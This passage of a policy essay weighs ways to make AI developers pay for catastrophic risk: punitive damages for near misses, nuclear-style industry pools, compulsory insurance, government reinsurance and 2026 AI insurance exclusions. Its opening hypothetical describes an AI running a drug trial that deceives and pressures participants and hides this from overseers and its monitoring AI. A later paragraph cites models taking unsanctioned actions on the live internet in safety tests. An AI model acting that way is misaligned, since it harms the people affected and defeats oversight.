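Weil would make developers pay in advance for the risk of a catastrophe whose damages they couldn't cover. They would pay when one of their systems causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining. It hides this from its human overseers and from the AI system that monitors it. The drug harms 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million.

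Suppose the jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average:

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The company would pay $2.01 billion in total, which would cover the catastrophic risk even though no catastrophe happened.

Weil acknowledges two obstacles in existing law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims could seldom prove in AI cases. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. The constitutional right to due process has also made courts reluctant to approve punitive damages that are a high multiple of the ordinary damages, and the multiple here is 200. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples, but this obstacle is harder to remove because a statute can't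 override a constitutional limit.

The size of the award would also depend on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly. An estimate of 0.02% would lead to punitive damages of $200 million, and an estimate of 2% would lead to $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but a jury's mistake could bankrupt a company whose system was not especially dangerous, while a regulator can correct a bad estimate the next year.

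Even a perfect estimate of the risk would give a developer the right incentive only if every deployment that created such a risk led to a successful lawsuit. If one in ten did, the developer would expect to pay for a tenth of the risk it created, unless courts made each award ten times larger. If a catastrophe comes without an earlier near miss, the developer never pays at all. Weil accepts this limit but sees no strong reason to expect catastrophes to come without near misses.

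The events of 2026 partly support Weil. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. Such near misses are evidently not rare. But courts can award punitive damages only if a victim sues, and these incidents hurt few people. Hugging Face, which has perhaps the best claim, does not plan to sue.

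### The nuclear industry's two layers and its cap

The Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators waive their defences after a serious accident, also determines where the money comes from. Henson describes two layers, with figures that date from 2022 to 2024 and are probably higher now:

- **Private insurance.** Each operator buys as much liability cover as the market offers, which was $500 million per reactor.
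- **The industry's pool.** If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country pays a share, up to $131 million for each of its reactors.

With roughly 100 commercial reactors, the pool adds about $13 billion. The industry's liability stops there. If the damage is greater, Congress reviews the situation and decides whether to provide more money.

Congress limited liability for nuclear accidents because an industry spokesman warned it in 1956 that private companies would otherwise abandon nuclear power. Nobody knew what a serious accident would cost, and senators later admitted that the original limit was arbitrary. No accident has tested the pool. Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst American accident, cost the insurers $71 million in claims and legal expenses. They paid evacuated families' living expenses without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault.

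Henson proposes something similar for AI. Companies would need a licence, which would require basic insurance that a start-up could afford. AI companies would also keep a common fund for harm beyond what the insurance covers, and no company would owe anything more once both the insurance and the fund ran out. Henson doesn't set the amounts but expects the fund to be large because there are tens of thousands of AI companies.

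Having so many contributors is also a weakness. If 20,000 companies each promised $1 million, the fund would total $20 billion, but most contributors would be small firms with no influence over the few that might cause a catastrophe. Nuclear operators can judge one another's work because they all run the same kind of plant, but a start-up that makes scheduling software can't tell whether a frontier laboratory has isolated its hacking tests properly.

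Weil opposes capping developers' liability. Regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so they can control the danger even if operators don't pay for the worst accidents. Nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, so Weil wants developers to bear the risk of catastrophe themselves or through private insurers. On this view, a cap suits a law meant to compensate victims but not one meant to prevent disasters.

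The earlier table supports this argument. If the law capped liability at $5 billion, a developer worth $500 billion would have the same incentives as one worth $5 billion, and it too would choose the basic regime. A cap makes little difference to a developer worth less than the cap, so it does the most damage to the incentives of the largest developers, which also train most of the strongest models. The pool would help the victims of developers worth less than the cap, and a legislature could avoid the damage to incentives by creating the pool without the cap.

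CSIS also points out that a reactor accident happens at one known site under one regulator, while a flaw in a widely used model could hurt thousands of businesses at once, in different industries and countries. An AI version of the Act would need its own way to decide when separate losses count as one accident.

### Making developers answer for one another

Friedman, writing for the legal website Lawfare, proposes a pool with no fixed limit that only frontier developers would join. If one of them caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the harm, the others would have to cover the rest. State guaranty funds work this way when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula could estimate from its training compute, parameter counts and AI revenue.

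Suppose the $5 billion developer in the table chooses the basic regime. Its rivals then face a 1% chance of having to pay the other $195 billion, an expected cost of $1.95 billion. Moving to the comprehensive regime would cost $190 million more and cut the rivals' expected cost to $195 million, so they would gain even if they paid for the improvement themselves. Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on standards and auditing one another, and suggests an antitrust exemption so they can do this legally.

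Reddy offers some historical support in a blog post, writing that the nuclear industry created its self-regulatory body partly because operators realised that another company's negligence could cost them money. But AI developers are fierce competitors and may be much less willing to let rivals inspect their work. They also have little power over developers in other countries, or over companies like B that modify models after release.

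A more basic problem with Friedman's formula is that a developer that adopted the comprehensive regime would owe the same share as before if the size of its models and its revenue stayed the same. Developers could therefore reduce their share by being smaller, but being more careful wouldn't reduce it. The formula would need to include the results of outside safety audits to do what Friedman wants.

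Sharing the cost might also make each developer less careful. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay only after the developer that caused the harm has lost everything it owns, so that each developer has as much to lose as before. Friedman is hesitant about this because bankruptcy could destroy a company that was about to make a major safety discovery. Alternatives include having the others start to pay above a fixed sum, or treating their payments as loans. But any exception for valuable companies would weaken the rule, since every large developer would claim to be valuable.

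The plan also needs a liability rule that lets victims win. If the responsible developer owes nothing because it was careful, its rivals owe nothing either, so the pool would give those rivals a stronger reason to act under strict liability than under negligence.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage required for more dangerous models. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself could not deploy the model. A developer would start paying for the risk as soon as it deployed a model, and its insurer, which could lose money if the model caused harm, would examine the developer's precautions.

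Suppose the law required the developer in the table to carry $50 billion of insurance, and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out. The premium would be $500 million under the basic regime and $50 million under the comprehensive one. Switching to the comprehensive regime costs $190 million and saves $450 million in premiums, so the developer would switch. Victims of a catastrophe would have $55 billion to share instead of $5 billion.

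The calculation holds only if the insurer can tell the two regimes apart. If it charged the same premium for both, the developer would stay with the basic regime. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that even crude premiums help because they rise with a company's size and the scale of its deployments, which discourages it from doing too much. Such premiums improve decisions about how widely to deploy a model, but not about how carefully to build it.

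Insurers have improved safety before. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that nearly every US state requires car insurance, and that insurers pay for independent crash-prevention ratings because they bear the cost of accidents. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, adds that workplace injuries halved between 1926 and 1945, after the law made employers responsible for them and insurers began inspecting factories. Insurers were surely not the only cause, since machines and working practices were also changing.

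Cyber insurance is a more recent and less encouraging example. CSIS summarises a 2025 study in which the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the policy scholar Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked few hard questions about security, and may have encouraged extortion by reimbursing ransoms. Trout replies that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and require certain protections. AI insurers could likewise test a model by attacking it, which nobody can do to a working reactor.

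The lack of past losses may be a smaller problem for insurers than it seems. According to Trout, nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, which proved roughly right. The estimate in a government report of the time was once in 20,000 years. Trout also thinks that liability without fault would make insurers better at preventing harm. Under negligence, an insurer can save money by hiring good lawyers or keeping evidence of carelessness hidden. If fault didn't matter, the insurer would have to reduce the number of accidents to save money.

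A legislature would need to decide who counts as an insurer. Large companies often use a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent, and CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both considered one. A captive holds the developer's own money and isn't independent enough to impose standards on it, so it would satisfy an insurance requirement while adding little money or oversight. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026) proposes one for frontier developers that would enforce standards, review incidents and fund safety research. It would resemble Friedman's pool, except that developers would pay before a disaster and independent staff would do the monitoring.

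### The government as last insurer

Some harms are too large for any private arrangement to cover. An earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), proposes that the government cover developers against such harms and charge each developer a compulsory fee based on its risk. For a $200 billion catastrophe, the fee would be $2 billion under the basic regime and $200 million under the comprehensive one, so the developer would again choose the comprehensive regime. The fee would work even for a catastrophe that left nobody to pay or compensate, because the developer would pay it beforehand.

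To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers' own. Because developers have a reason to give low estimates, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards people for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy. It would be less reliable if developers agreed on their answers in advance, or if they could save far more in fees than they could earn by answering honestly.

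Political pressure could also keep premiums too low. After the attacks of September 2001, private insurers withdrew from terrorism risk and the government offered cover at subsidised rates. If the government did the same for AI, developers would pay too little for protection against their largest liabilities and might take even less care than a company facing bankruptcy.

These remedies can be combined. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for catastrophes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) recommends raising some of the money through catastrophe bonds. Investors earn interest on these bonds but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

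### What insurers covered in 2026

In 2026, American insurers were mostly trying to cover less AI risk. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, explains what each removes from a business's general liability policy:

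- The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- A narrower one removes only personal and advertising injury.
- A third removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers products and completed work.

The first and third exclude the kinds of harm that strict liability has traditionally covered.

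PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the insurers that asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from coverage. Regulators approved more than 80% of such requests, according to The Information. An insurer with permission might not use the exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. But *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force in August, and no replacement product from the state-approved market.

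Some AI exclusions in insurance policies are very broad. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business might lose its cover if a claimant merely alleged that AI was used. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

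A few specialists sell insurance for AI. CSIS reports limits of $25 million at Armilla and $50 million at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. Munich Re pays if a model performs worse than an agreed standard. A $50 million policy could pay for all the harm from the attack on the hospital, but only if C had bought one that covered deliberate misuse by its own customer.

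Frontier developers need far more than this. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in insurance for emerging AI risks. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has warned that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, and that its insurance did not fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

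Insurers' main worry is that many losses will arrive together. An insurer can cover 10,000 houses because they seldom burn down on the same day, but one flaw in a popular model could produce 10,000 claims at once. Dropping the fault requirement would not change this risk. It might make each claim easier to predict, as Trout argues, but insurers would also have to pay for accidents that careful developers cause.

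### What a liability rule can ask of insurers

The ARCH Act's threshold for property damage is $1 billion, more than three times OpenAI's reported cover. If a legislature required developers to insure against that much harm today, many of them probably couldn't buy a policy. The requirement would then work as a ban for most developers, with an exception for those rich enough to cover themselves. Insurers' willingness to sell cover is an odd basis for a ban, even if some people would welcome one on the most dangerous models. An insurer may refuse a risk because it is large, or only because it knows too little about the developer's work to assess it.

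A more workable requirement may be that of the Price-Anderson Act, which requires nuclear operators to buy as much insurance as the market offers. An AI law could do the same, so the required amount would grow with the market. Private insurance would cover little at first, so an industry pool or a government scheme would have to cover nearly all of a catastrophe. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and AI models may change beyond recognition over the next 20.

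Insurers could more easily offer more coverage if they had better information. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents and licensed outside auditors who could check a developer's precautions. Both would help insurers distinguish the comprehensive regime from the basic one, and would help courts and regulators if the insurance market never grew large enough.

Strict liability doesn't have to wait for any of this, because a court can hold an uninsured developer liable, and a large developer could pay for harms the size of the hospital's from its own funds. Insurance would matter first for smaller companies like B and C, and policies already on sale could cover the sums involved. A legislature could therefore now require companies that modify or deploy models for risky work to carry modest cover, provided the policies could not exclude the harms the law made those companies liable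 for.
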